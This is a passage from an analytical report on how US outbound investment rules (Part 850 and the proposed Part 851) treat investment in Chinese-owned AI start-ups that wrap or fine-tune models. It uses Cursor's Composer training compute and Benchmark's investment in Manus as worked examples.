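| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (Cursor's own) | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 76.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 66.5 |

All these scores come from Cursor's own scaffold. The largest gain is on CursorBench, which draws its tasks from the working sessions of the company's engineers and so resembles the training most closely. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain almost disappears if the baseline is the 73.0 that Moonshot reports for Kimi. Cursor's training made Kimi much better at the kind of work Cursor's customers do, but these scores are weaker evidence that it improved the model in general.

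Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026, built on the same Kimi base. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company used 25 times as many artificial training tasks as before. For some of them, an agent deleted a feature from a working program, and the model had to rebuild it so that the program passed its tests again. Cursor also releases test versions of Composer, uses customers' interactions with them as a training signal, and publishes improved versions several times a day.

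*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents. The model was less competitive on Terminal-Bench, where *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) lists its score as 69.3 per cent, against 82.7 for GPT-5.5.

All of this took a lot of computing power. Cursor says its own training accounted for 85 per cent of the computing power used for Composer 2.5, The Decoder reports. Only a rough estimate of the absolute amount is possible. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Kimi K2, the model from which Moonshot developed K2.5, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Digital Applied (2026), and uses 32 billion parameters at a time, so its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. In Cursor's chart, as Build Fast with AI describes it, this was 7.5 per cent of the total, so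 Cursor's own share would be about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

Ten thousand H200s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would need about 100 days for that. Cursor trained Composer 2 on newer Nvidia chips with lower-precision arithmetic and probably did the same for Composer 2.5, which would have required fewer chips. Even so, this takes far more computing power than a company needs if it only writes a scaffold. If the Singapore company had a parent in Shanghai and wanted that much capacity in a data centre outside the United States, the data centre's operator would need a licence under the November 2026 rule, whose limit is about 760 H200s.

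In April 2026 Cursor wrote that it had been "bottlenecked by compute" and would use Colossus, the data-centre complex of Elon Musk's xAI. It then began training a larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times the total computing power. SpaceX completed its $60 billion acquisition of Cursor in August (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). Cursor (2026) describes Grok 4.6, released the same week, as an early result of the joint work.

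### Do wrappers advance AI?

Manus is an agent start-up with Chinese founders. In 2025, lawyers for one of its American investors argued that because Manus trained none of the models it used, it did not advance Chinese AI. Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital's ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reports that Manus fine-tuned some of them. Its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, had claimed on X that its agent showed "emergent capabilities", which usually means abilities nobody deliberately built in. It is unclear from his claim whether those abilities came from Manus's software or from the models inside it.

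The lawyers' side can point out that a start-up's performance depends heavily on its model supplier. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 in an unchanged scaffold added about 24 points, so a start-up that lost access to the best models could probably not make up the difference with better software. More computing power per task would not solve this either, since AISI found that the ability to use it seems to depend on the model.

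Agent techniques are also widely available. Mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode are open source, and NanoHarness came within about 2 points of Claude Code on the long programming tasks. Gundlach and colleagues note that Claude Code's scaffolding code leaked in March. If a government stopped one start-up from using a published technique, others could still use it. But this availability also helps companies in a rival country get more out of whatever models they have.

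It is less clear whether better models will soon make scaffolds unnecessary. The results on software repairs suggest they might, but Hu and colleagues think labs may have trained their models specifically for such tasks, which have had a lot of attention. On newer and more open-ended work, the better models gained more from a complex scaffold. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that software written for a particular task kept an advantage over general agents with the same model. A start-up's advantage may therefore last until its field becomes popular enough for labs to train their models for it.

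Zhang and colleagues argue that no model can replace the scaffold, because the model receives only the information that the scaffold passes to it and cannot recover from errors that the scaffold does not report. This is a good reason to expect agents to keep needing a scaffold, but not to expect a start-up's scaffold to be better than the lab's.

The lab may have the advantage. Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to concentrate the industry further, partly because a lab can train its model inside its own scaffold and adapt each to the other. An outside company with only API access cannot do this. Cursor did it by training an open-weight model, but then needed so much computing power that it became part of a much larger company.

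A start-up can go beyond writing a scaffold by fine-tuning an existing model on a smaller scale than Cursor did. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically took less than 1 per cent of the computation used in the original training. For Kimi K2, 1 per cent would be about 3 × 10²² operations, which 64 H200s could do in two weeks. That is far below the limit of the November rule, so a small company with a Chinese parent could rent the chips without its supplier needing a licence under that rule. The Singapore company could train on its records of what its agent did on earlier tasks, which competitors cannot download.

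## The outbound investment rule in force and the Manus case

The Singapore company could fine-tune a model on rented chips without anyone needing a chip licence. But American venture funds own part of it, and separate rules govern their investments. In Executive Order 14105, signed on 9 August 2023, President Biden declared a national emergency over the progress of "countries of concern" in technologies with military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber uses. He directed the Treasury to restrict American investment in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The order's annex names only China, together with Hong Kong and Macau, as a country of concern.

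The U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), the preamble to the final regulations, lists what worried officials about American investment besides the money: the prestige, help with management, contacts with skilled staff and other investors, and access to markets that an investor brings. The regulations, known as Part 850, took effect on 2 January 2025, and their text is in the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024).

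Under the outbound investment rule, investors must work out for themselves whether a deal is prohibited, allowed with a notice, or outside the rule, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). The Treasury does not screen deals one by one, though people often call the rule investment screening.

### Which investors and which deals

The duties fall on US persons: American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, entities organised under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone physically in the United States. The definition covers a Delaware venture fund but not the Singapore company, even if half of that company's engineers work in California.

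An American investor cannot avoid the rule by investing through a foreign subsidiary or fund it controls. It must take "all reasonable steps" to keep that entity out of prohibited deals and must report the entity's notifiable ones. An American executive at a foreign-owned fund may not direct a prohibited investment either, but can step aside from the negotiations and the decision.

Buying shares is the most common covered transaction. The rule also covers joint ventures, new or converted operations in China, and loans that come with shareholder-like rights, such as a board seat. When an American venture fund buys into a Chinese start-up, the fund has duties under the rule but its passive investors do not. A passive investor in a foreign fund may have duties if it knew the fund was likely to invest in Chinese AI, chips or quantum technology.

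Start-ups often raise early money through notes that later convert into shares. The rule treats buying such a note and converting it as separate transactions, so an investor is not allowed to convert it if the company has moved into prohibited work in the meantime. Commenters asked for a safe harbour for such cases, but the U.S. Treasury refused, noting that investors can ask the company for contractual assurances about its future activities.

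Publicly traded securities are mostly exempt, and so is employees' pay in shares or options. An American engineer could therefore accept stock options from the Singapore company. The Treasury can also exempt a deal it considers in the national interest.

Ordinary commercial contracts, including those for licensing, consulting and procurement, are outside the rule unless the parties use them to evade it. A US lab can therefore sell API access to a Chinese start-up without making a covered transaction. Advice is also outside the rule. One commenter argued that the rule was really meant to regulate expertise and professional networks, which the president's emergency powers do not allow. The Treasury replied that the rule regulates only transactions, and that giving someone access to expertise or contacts is not a transaction. So an American who takes no shares may coach a Chinese founder for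 free, although such help was among the reasons for the executive order behind the rule.

### When a company counts as Chinese

The target of the investment must be a "person of a country of concern". A company meets this test in any of several ways:

- It is incorporated or has its headquarters in China.
- Its principal place of business is in China, which means the place from which its managers mainly direct its activities.
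- The Chinese government controls it or owns at least half of it.
- Chinese citizens or permanent residents, or other persons of a country of concern, together hold at least 50 per cent of its votes, its equity or the voting power of its board.

American citizens and green-card holders do not count toward the 50 per cent, even if they are also Chinese citizens. Chinese citizens who live in a third country do count, and so do those with a second nationality other than American. Commenters asked the Treasury to exclude people who had moved away from China, but it answered that Chinese law might still compel them to disclose information.

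Suppose the Singapore company's founders own 45 per cent of it, Chinese employees own 6 per cent and American funds own the rest. The Treasury adds up the stakes of unrelated holders, so the company counts as 51 per cent Chinese-owned. It would also count as Chinese if the employees owned no shares and Chinese citizens held three of the five board seats. The company is not Chinese under the chip rules, which are based on its headquarters and its parent. Moving to San Francisco would not change its status under the investment rule unless enough of the founders got green cards.

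A company can also be covered through its business in China. A foreign holding company with a stake in a Chinese firm that does covered work becomes a covered foreign person when that firm accounts for more than half of the holding company's revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses. A contractual right to direct the Chinese firm's management can substitute for the stake. If the Singapore company did its engineering through a Beijing subsidiary that accounted for most of its costs, it could be covered even with no Chinese shareholders.

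### Developing an AI system

The rule covers a Chinese-owned company only if it carries out a covered activity, which for AI means that it "develops" an "AI system" of a specified kind.

The definition of an AI system has two parts. Paragraph (a) covers a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for goals that people set, which includes a language model. Paragraph (b) adds "any data system, software, hardware, application, tool, or utility" that runs wholly or partly on such a system. The agent that compares packaging suppliers is therefore an AI system under paragraph (b), even though someone else owns the model.

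The rule defines developing a system as working on it at any point before mass production, and its examples include "design or substantive modification". Under these two definitions alone, designing an agent would count as developing an AI system. Commenters noticed this before the rule was final, pointing out that many technology firms now use AI in their products without developing it. Several asked the Treasury to delete paragraph (b).

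The Treasury kept the paragraph but added Note 2, which makes a large difference to downstream start-ups. Under the note, a company that builds on another company's model or system counts as developing an AI system only if it does the designing or modifying "with respect to the third-party AI model" or system. A scaffold that leaves the model unchanged does not meet that condition, and neither does routine maintenance. But the Treasury considers a modification substantive if it aims to "advance or repurpose the performance, function, or capability" of the model, or if it affects security features, for instance by removing safeguards.

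Fine-tuning normally aims to make a model perform better at some task, so it seems to be a substantive modification. Note 3 supports this reading because it exempts a company that customises, configures or fine-tunes another company's model "strictly for its own internal, non-commercial use" (for example, "not for sale or licensing"). The exemption would be unnecessary if fine-tuning never counted as development. A retailer that tunes a model to sort its own invoices is exempt, but the note does not plainly cover a start-up that sells subscriptions to a tuned model. Even if the start-up falls outside the note, its investors can be liable only if the system meets one of the rule's thresholds.

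Note 3 also leaves some doubt about simple wrappers, because it lists customising and configuring next to fine-tuning, and the instructions that a start-up sends to a model could count as configuration. Investors probably have the better argument if they say that the rule does not cover wrappers. The instructions leave the model itself unchanged, and the Treasury did not want to cover AI for consumers and other civilian users that poses no threat to national security.

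On a literal reading of Note 2, even a Chinese company that built a targeting tool for the army on an unmodified open-weight model would not be developing an AI system under paragraph (b). The Treasury could answer that the whole tool is a system under paragraph (a), which Note 2 does not mention. The same argument would make many harmless agents AI systems, but they would still need to meet a threshold to be covered.

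### End uses and computing power

The thresholds depend on what the system is for or on how much computing power went into training it.

| Ground | Investor must notify | Investor may not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | System is designed to be usable for this | System is designed only for this, or its developer intends this use |
| Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots | Developer intends this use | Not on this ground alone |
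| Training on data of any kind | More than 10²³ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Training mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | More than 10²⁴ operations |

(Penetration testing means trying to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses.) If the Chinese company is on certain government lists, such as the Entity List, an investment that would otherwise need only a notice is prohibited.

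The uses in the second row are broad. Commenters asked the Treasury to separate defensive cybersecurity from offensive hacking, and to leave out robots for surgery and cars. The Treasury did neither, although Note 3 exempts a company that tunes a model for its own cybersecurity. A Chinese-owned start-up that fine-tunes a model to help customers protect their networks is therefore covered, however little computing power it uses, and its American investors must notify the Treasury.

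Most office software is easier to classify. An early draft of the rule seemed to treat any system that could mine text or recognise images as a surveillance tool, but the Treasury reworded it to list such features only as examples of what might contribute to surveillance. An investor can judge what a system is designed for by looking at the developer's funding and customers, the training data, and how far the developer has customised the model. An agent that reads suppliers' price lists for a purchasing department would not count as a surveillance system just because it reads a lot of text.

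Computing power is a cruder test, but investors can check it without guessing anyone's intentions. The Treasury set the lower end of large-scale models at 10²³ operations after looking at how many publicly known Chinese models that threshold would cover. Several commenters wanted the prohibition to start at 10²⁶, partly to match Biden's separate order on AI safety, but the Treasury chose 10²⁵, which already covered some Chinese models.

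### Whether the base model's training counts

A start-up can estimate its own share with the rule of thumb used earlier for Cursor:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A start-up that fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens needs about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹, or 4.2 × 10²⁰, operations. That is about 1/240 of the threshold for a notice and 1/24,000 of the threshold for the prohibition. The start-up would have to train the model on about 240 billion tokens to reach even the lower threshold on its own.

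The result is different if the original training also counts. If the base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, that training would have taken about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, well above the threshold for a notice, and the fine-tuning would have added less than 0.01 per cent. Even a model with only 7 billion parameters would exceed the lower threshold if trained on that much text.

The regulation covers a system "trained using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold but does not specify which training counts. In the preamble, the U.S. Treasury explains that it means the total computing power needed to train the system. This includes the training of each pre-trained model that a developer combines, and of both models when a developer transfers knowledge from one to another. The Treasury also expects anyone whose system is "derived from" other AI systems to evaluate the combined computing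 power.

The examples do not include fine-tuning, but a fine-tuned model is derived from its base in the ordinary sense of the word, so the base model's training appears to count. This reading is open to some dispute because the phrase is in the preamble, not the regulation. The Treasury's later FAQs repeat the examples about combining models and transferring knowledge, but also omit fine-tuning. The preamble treats an adapted model as a new system when assessing its end use, but makes no such allowance for computing power.

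For a Chinese-owned start-up with a civilian product, the possible results are as follows.

| What the start-up does | If only its own training counts | If the base model's training counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Builds an agent on an unmodified model | No duty | No duty |
| Fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model for its own staff | No duty | No duty |
| Fine-tunes the same model for a product it sells | No duty | Investor must notify |
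| Fine-tunes a model trained with over 10²⁵ operations for a product it sells | No duty | Investor may not invest |
| Does as much training as Cursor did for Composer 2.5 | Investor may not invest | Investor may not invest |

Under the rule in the fourth row, American funds may be barred from investing in a start-up that lightly tunes an American frontier model through the lab's own service. One commenter told the Treasury in 2024 that some widely available commercial models had already been trained with 10²⁵ operations, and frontier labs have grown a great deal since. If the start-up instead tunes Moonshot's Kimi K2, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the funds need only notify the Treasury. An investor could reasonably doubt that the Treasury meant to favour companies that build on Chinese models.

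Some start-ups never use a large model's weights but train a smaller model on examples generated by a stronger one. That looks like a transfer of knowledge, so the stronger model's training may also count toward the threshold.

### What the investor has to find out

An investor is liable only if it knew the relevant facts at the time of the deal. Knowledge includes awareness that a fact is highly probable. It also includes "reason to know", which the Treasury judges by what a reasonable and diligent inquiry would have revealed. The Treasury considers what the investor asked, whether it used public sources and commercial databases, and whether it ignored warning signs such as evasive answers.

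Investors had complained that such inquiries are difficult in China and that venture deals move quickly. They asked for a list of covered companies, or for protection if they relied in good faith on a company's written assurances. The Treasury rejected both requests. It thought a list would always be incomplete and would encourage companies to restructure to stay off it. Written assurances help an investor's case if there are no warning signs, but they do not guarantee protection.

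An investor considering a downstream start-up can sensibly ask which models it uses, whether it has altered any of them, and, if so, for whom and with how much computing power. If the model is closed, the start-up may not know how much computing power its supplier used to train it. The U.S. Treasury lets an investor proceed if, after a proper inquiry, it still lacks the knowledge that would make the deal a covered one. But published estimates of the computing power used to train a model are public information, and an investor who never looked for them would be in a weaker position.

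Whether the rule covers an investment depends on what the company does, or is very likely to do, when the investor buys in. An American fund could back a Chinese-owned company that only writes scaffolds, without having to monitor it afterwards, and keep its shares if the company later decided to train models, as Cursor did. This would not hold if the business plan already included the training, because the fund would then have known that it was coming. Each new funding round is also a new transaction.

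If the deal needs a notice, the investor files it within 30 days after completion, so it does not delay the deal. The notice includes a signed certification that it is accurate. The Treasury may ask questions, but normally it only acknowledges receipt. An investor who learns later that a completed deal was covered has 30 days from then to report it.

When the rule came out, the maximum civil penalty for breaking it was $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The Treasury can also refer criminal cases to the Attorney General and force the investor to sell if the deal was prohibited.

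### Benchmark's investment in Manus

On 9 May 2025, about four months after the rule took effect, Semafor reported that the Treasury was looking into a $75 million funding round for Manus. Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led the round and had not notified the Treasury. After other investors publicly criticised the deal, the Treasury asked Benchmark whether the rule covered it and, if not, why not.

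Several American law firms had already told Benchmark that the outbound investment rule did not apply to its investment in Manus, because Manus was a wrapper that did not develop its own models and was not really based in China. Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, was incorporated in the Cayman Islands. Its staff worked in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China, and it kept its data outside China on servers that Western companies ran.

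Some of Benchmark's competitors criticized its investment in Manus. Josh Wolfe of Lux Capital wrote that it "makes zero sense". Delian Asparouhov of Founders Fund called Benchmark's partners "assets to China", though he said he was not accusing them of being Chinese assets. Benchmark's Bill Gurley had argued a month earlier that American limits on chip sales would speed up Chinese AI, but he did not comment on Manus.

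At a Senate hearing the day before the report came out, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was asked if the investment was in the national interest. He replied that America's great advantage was attracting the best people and giving them access to venture capital. That is an argument for bringing founders to the United States, so it only partly supports investing in a company with staff in four countries.

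Semafor's commentator thought that Benchmark might have a legitimate case, because $75 million does not pay for much AI research, but that somebody should have vetted the deal. The sum is small for a frontier lab but large compared with the cost of reaching the rule's lower threshold of 10²³ operations. On the assumptions used earlier for Cursor, 64 H200s could do that many operations in about six and a half weeks, and a company with $75 million could easily rent them.

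### The lawyers' arguments against the text

Benchmark needed only one of the two arguments to succeed, because the rule applies only to a company that both counts as Chinese and carries out a covered activity.

The argument about models is sound to the extent that Manus used them unmodified. Its agent ran partly on Anthropic's Claude, and Note 2 protects a company that merely builds software around such a model. The lawyers also claimed that Manus did not advance Chinese AI. That may matter to the purpose of the executive order, but Part 850 contains no such test. For the same reason, it makes no legal difference whether the agent had the "emergent capabilities" that Manus's chief scientist claimed.

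Manus also fine-tuned some of its models for a product it sold. Note 3 offers no clear protection for those models, so the lawyers' case depends on the thresholds. A general-purpose agent for office work and research does not obviously have any of the listed end uses, which leaves computing power as the remaining test. If only Manus's own training counted, the total was probably far below 10²³ operations. If the base model's training counted too, the investment would have required a notice for almost any large recent model, and would have been illegal if the base model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Semafor does not identify the models that Manus fine-tuned, but Manus used some models from Alibaba, which publishes the weights of many of its models.

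The argument about location is weaker. Incorporation in the Cayman Islands rules out only one of the grounds for counting a company as Chinese, and the location of its servers is irrelevant to all of them. The location of its staff matters mainly as evidence of where managers ran the business. Benzinga, citing the Financial Times, reports that a sister company in Beijing, which chief executive Xiao Hong and others founded in 2022, partly developed Manus. If Xiao and his colleagues were still managing the group from Beijing when Benchmark invested, its principal place of business was in China.

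Ownership could lead to the same result. The Information's *The Asterisk on Benchmark's Manus Exit* (2026) reports that the round valued Manus at roughly $500 million, so $75 million would have bought about 15 per cent. If Chinese citizens and companies held at least 50 percentage points of the remaining 85, Manus was a person of a country of concern wherever its offices were. Holding a majority of the votes or board seats would also have been enough.

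On balance, Benchmark had a good case if it could show that Manus had not substantially modified any large model. Once Manus fine-tuned models for its customers, sending a notice would have been safer, unless one of those models was above the threshold for prohibition. A notice would have cost little, while the maximum penalty for a $75 million investment was $150 million.

### The move to Singapore

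Manus moved to Singapore in June 2025, according to Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* (2026). Benzinga reports that Manus's Beijing offices were empty by August, although the sister company was still registered there. The group already had a company in Singapore, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., which Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* identifies as the agent's operator and developer.

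The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the Treasury's inquiry contributed to the move. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) describes a broader pressure on such companies. Large institutions that invest in venture funds face questions about their exposure to China. They pass the pressure on to the fund managers, who then invest in start-ups with Chinese origins, or continue to support them, only if the start-ups restructure. The law firm has seen several prominent AI companies close Chinese entities, move their teams abroad and give up the Chinese market to get American capital.

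These measures do not always solve the legal problem. Moving the managers changes a company's principal place of business, and closing a Chinese subsidiary removes the costs and revenue that could bring a foreign parent under the rule, but neither changes the founders' citizenship. If Manus's Chinese shareholders still held half the equity after the move, an American fund joining the next round would have faced the same question about fine-tuning. The restructuring may have done more to reassure cautious investors than to take the company outside the rule.

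The Treasury does not appear to have announced any outcome of its inquiry. Meta agreed to buy Manus for more than $2 billion in December 2025, and China ordered the parties to undo the sale in April 2026. Benchmark had already distributed its returns by then, according to The Information.

### What the Treasury gets to see

The Treasury wanted notices mainly to learn where American money was going in sensitive fields and to help it decide on future policy. But an investor who concludes that a company is only a wrapper files nothing. In the Manus case, the Treasury inquired only after other investors had complained in public. If venture funds generally accept the reasoning of Benchmark's lawyers, officials will learn little from the notices about downstream start-ups.

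Congress had difficulty finding out how the programme was working. In a letter of 5 November 2025, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Elizabeth Warren and four other Democratic senators asked the Treasury how many transactions investors had reported since January, what patterns it had found, and what additional powers it needed. President Trump had ordered a review of the programme, with recommendations due by 1 April, and the senators complained that the Treasury had still published nothing about the review.

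The senators said the duty to notify covers "commercial AI applications". That description is broader than Part 850, which covers a commercial application only if the company has developed the underlying system and meets one of the thresholds. The Treasury's October 2026 proposal would remove much of that difference.

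## The proposal to bar investment in developers of any AI system

Part 850 rests on an executive order, so a later president could end the programme by revoking the order. Congress gave outbound screening a firmer legal basis on 18 December 2025, when it enacted the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act as part of the annual defence bill. On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed new regulations under the Act, Part 851, to replace Part 850. Part 851 would bar Americans from investing in a Chinese-controlled company that develops any AI system, regardless of the system's purpose or how much computing power was used to develop it.

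### What Congress decided and what it left to the Treasury

The COINS Act covers five sectors: chips, AI, quantum technology, supercomputing and hypersonic systems. The Treasury may add others if it consults congressional committees and takes public comments, and it has proposed to add biotechnology. The Act also lets the Treasury amend or replace Part 850. The law firm Covington (2025) found that the Act defines a covered transaction in essentially the same way as Part 850.

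According to the Treasury's press release, reproduced in *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), the COINS Act directs the Treasury to require notice of some deals and forbid others. But *Outbound Investment* (2025), a blog post that cites the law firm Debevoise, reports that the Act allows the Treasury to prohibit deals without requiring it to. The Act also leaves the technical limits of each category to the Treasury. On that reading, the flat ban on AI investment is the Treasury's own choice, and the final rule could return to a system of tiers without new legislation.

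The public has until 7 December 2026 to comment on the proposal. The Act gives the Treasury 450 days from enactment to issue final regulations, a deadline the law firm Steptoe calculates as 13 March 2027. Part 850 stays in force in the meantime. The new rules would not be retroactive, according to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), a client alert from Wiley Rein. The Act's provisions last seven years, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* notes.

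An American fund could therefore keep shares it bought lawfully in 2025 or 2026. But if Part 851 follows Part 850 in treating a new funding round or the conversion of a note into shares as a new transaction, the fund could have trouble doing either with the same company. A fund that lends money to a start-up in January 2027 may then be barred from converting the loan into shares in April.

### An end to the thresholds

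The proposal drops both tests that Part 850 applies to AI systems, end use and computing power, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026). WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) likewise states that an American could not invest in a covered company that develops any "super intelligence system", or SI system.

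"Super intelligence" (SI) is a new name for AI. Stan (2026), in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*, traces it to President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026. A spelling checker that contains a small language model could be an SI system. Under the proposal, investors would also lose the option of reporting an AI deal and going ahead with it.

Suppose a Chinese-owned start-up takes an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, which its developer trained on a trillion tokens, and fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of price lists. By the usual rule of thumb, the original training took about 4.2 × 10²² operations, and the fine-tuning added a thousandth of that. Even if both count, the total is less than half of Part 850's lower threshold, so an American investor in this start-up has no duties today, but under the proposal could not invest at all.

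Rhodium Group reports that the new definition of an SI system includes anything that runs on a model, such as agent software, robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. The change is smaller for agents, because Part 850 already counts the Singapore company's packaging agent as an AI system. But with the thresholds gone, the proposal's reach depends largely on what counts as "developing" a system.

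### Building on another company's model

Two notes narrow Part 850's broad definition of developing: Note 2 for companies that build on somebody else's model without altering it, and Note 3 for those that fine-tune one only for internal use. While the thresholds existed, an investor could often ignore the notes, since a harmless civilian product met no threshold anyway. Under Part 851 they would be almost the only thing separating an AI developer from any software company that uses AI. The possible results for a company that counts as Chinese are these:

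| What the company does | Part 850 | Part 851 with both notes | Part 851 without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a finished AI tool for its office | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Fine-tunes a model for its own staff | No duty | No duty | Investor may not invest |
| Sells an agent that runs on an unmodified model | No duty | Probably no duty | Investor may not invest |
| Sells a product with a small fine-tuned model | Usually no duty | Investor may not invest | Investor may not invest |
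| Sells a product with a large fine-tuned model | Depends on whether the base model's training counts | Investor may not invest | Investor may not invest |

The proposal would bar investment in a company that fine-tunes a model for a product it sells, with or without the notes. The dispute over whether the base model's training counts could decide a case under Part 850, but it would no longer matter here.

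The outcome for a pure wrapper depends on the notes, and there is some reason to expect the Treasury to keep them. In its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the US Treasury describes Part 851 as incorporating "certain definitions and concepts" from the current rules where they are consistent with the Act. An exception for companies that do not modify a model would fit within the Treasury's power to set technical limits. The Treasury also wrote Note 2 in response to comments on its earlier draft.

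On the other hand, Rhodium Group lists agent software first among the things the new definition covers. Most small agent companies build on other people's models, so a rule that covered agents but left Note 2 unchanged would miss many agent developers. The phrase "certain" definitions also does not mean all definitions. Neither point is strong enough to predict with confidence how wrappers would be treated.

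Even with Note 2 in place, the wrapper's investors would face more legal risk than they do now. The argument that a whole agent is itself an AI system has little effect on a packaging agent under Part 850, but under Part 851 it would be enough to bar the investment. A short sentence in the final rule could prevent this by exempting products that run on an unmodified third-party model, and investors in downstream start-ups have good reason to ask for that exemption.

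### When a Chinese person directs the company

The COINS Act's definition of a covered foreign person includes a test of direction or control as well as one of 50 per cent ownership, according to Pillsbury. Under the proposal's control test, as Rhodium Group describes it, a company counts as Chinese if the power to direct its management lies with a Chinese citizen, permanent resident or company, or with a Chinese government body. That power can come from voting shares, from a contract "or otherwise".

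American securities regulations define control in nearly the same words. Under them, a person can control a company with well under half of the votes, depending on the facts of the case.

Suppose the Singapore company's founders own 35 per cent of its shares and American funds own the other 65. The founders hold two of the five board seats, nobody else on the board is Chinese, and everyone works in Singapore. The company does not count as Chinese under Part 850. Under the proposal, an investor would have to check whether the founders can direct the management. If the shareholders' agreement lets the founders choose the chief executive, they can probably do so by contract.

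The answer is less clear if the founders have no such right but one of them is the chief executive. That founder would have control on a literal reading, because a chief executive directs the management. On a narrower reading, control belongs to whoever can dismiss the chief executive, in this case a board with a non-Chinese majority. The narrower reading seems better, since otherwise a company with no Chinese shareholders would count as Chinese if it hired a chief executive from China. But a cautious fund might not rely on it, because the words "or otherwise" leave the Treasury a lot of room to interpret control more broadly.

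Rhodium Group reports that the proposal also expands the definition of "principal place of business" to include the location of a company's main business activities, regardless of where it is formally headquartered. A company whose executives have moved to Singapore while thirty of its forty engineers stay in Beijing would therefore struggle to argue that its principal place of business is Singapore. A company with half its engineers in each city and its customers in Europe might be harder to classify.

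Following the Act, the proposal covers Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia as well as China. It also names Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, though Stan reports that, according to the Treasury's fact sheet, Venezuela does not currently meet the definition. If the control test works the same way for each country, the ban would cover a start-up in Cyprus or Armenia controlled by Russian founders, even if they left Russia years ago and their only remaining tie to it is their passports.

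### Military lists, American executives and small investments

The US Defense Department's 1260H list names companies that the department considers Chinese military companies operating in the United States. Under the proposal, an investment that would otherwise need only a notice would become illegal if the target is on this list or, according to Rhodium Group, if one of the target's affiliates or subsidiaries is. Part 850 already does something similar with other government lists, including the Entity List.

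The new trigger would rarely matter for an AI start-up, because investing in one would be illegal anyway. It would affect chip companies more, since some deals with them would still need only a notice. It could become important for AI if the Treasury's final rule brought back a tier of AI deals that need only a notice. Investment would then still be barred in a start-up with a parent or subsidiary on the list, but not in an otherwise identical company.

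The proposal would also affect Americans who work for foreign companies. At present, an American partner in a London venture fund must stay out of decisions about prohibited deals but may lead a notifiable one without reporting it personally. Rhodium Group reports that the proposal would make such executives notify the Treasury themselves of any notifiable deal they knowingly direct. Since no AI deals would remain notifiable, the existing duty to stand aside would affect downstream start-ups more than the new duty to report. The partner could no longer lead an investment in a Chinese-owned start-up that sells a lightly tuned model, even though the money is British.

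The proposal seems to contain an exception for small sums. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that it would apply only to investments of more than $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. If the floor applies to the whole rule, as the article's wording suggests, an American could still put $25,000 into a Chinese-owned agent company. If it applies only to notices, it would not help AI start-ups, because no AI deal would need a notice. An investor who relied on this one sentence in a news report would risk making an illegal investment, since the exception in the regulation itself may be narrower.

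Either way, the floor is far below a normal venture round. It would matter to friends, relatives and individual backers who help a company through its first months, but it would not have helped Benchmark, which joined other investors in a Manus round 1,500 times the size of the floor.

### The Manus investment under the new text

Part 851 would not apply to an investment made in 2025, but the facts of the Manus case are useful for testing it and the two arguments Benchmark's lawyers made, one about location and one about models.

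Benchmark is an American firm, and it bought shares in a private company for well over $50,000. Neither the investor nor the transaction would exempt the deal from the new rule.

The argument about location would be much weaker. If most of Manus's engineering happened at its sister company in Beijing, the main-activities test would place Manus in China, although the product's servers were elsewhere. Manus would probably also count as Chinese under the control test, wherever its engineers worked. Xiao Hong and his co-founders ran the company, and if they held Chinese citizenship and enough power over its management, it counted as Chinese even if they owned less than half of it.

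Rhodium Group thinks the wider definition of a principal place of business is meant to prevent another case like Manus, because the Treasury struggled to justify its review after the company moved to Singapore. However, Semafor reported the review in May 2025, before Manus moved in June. The main-activities test would also be less effective against a company that really moves than Rhodium Group implies. Once Manus's staff had left Beijing, its main activities were outside China too. Only the tests of control and ownership would still have covered it, so they are more likely to stop the next company that follows its example.

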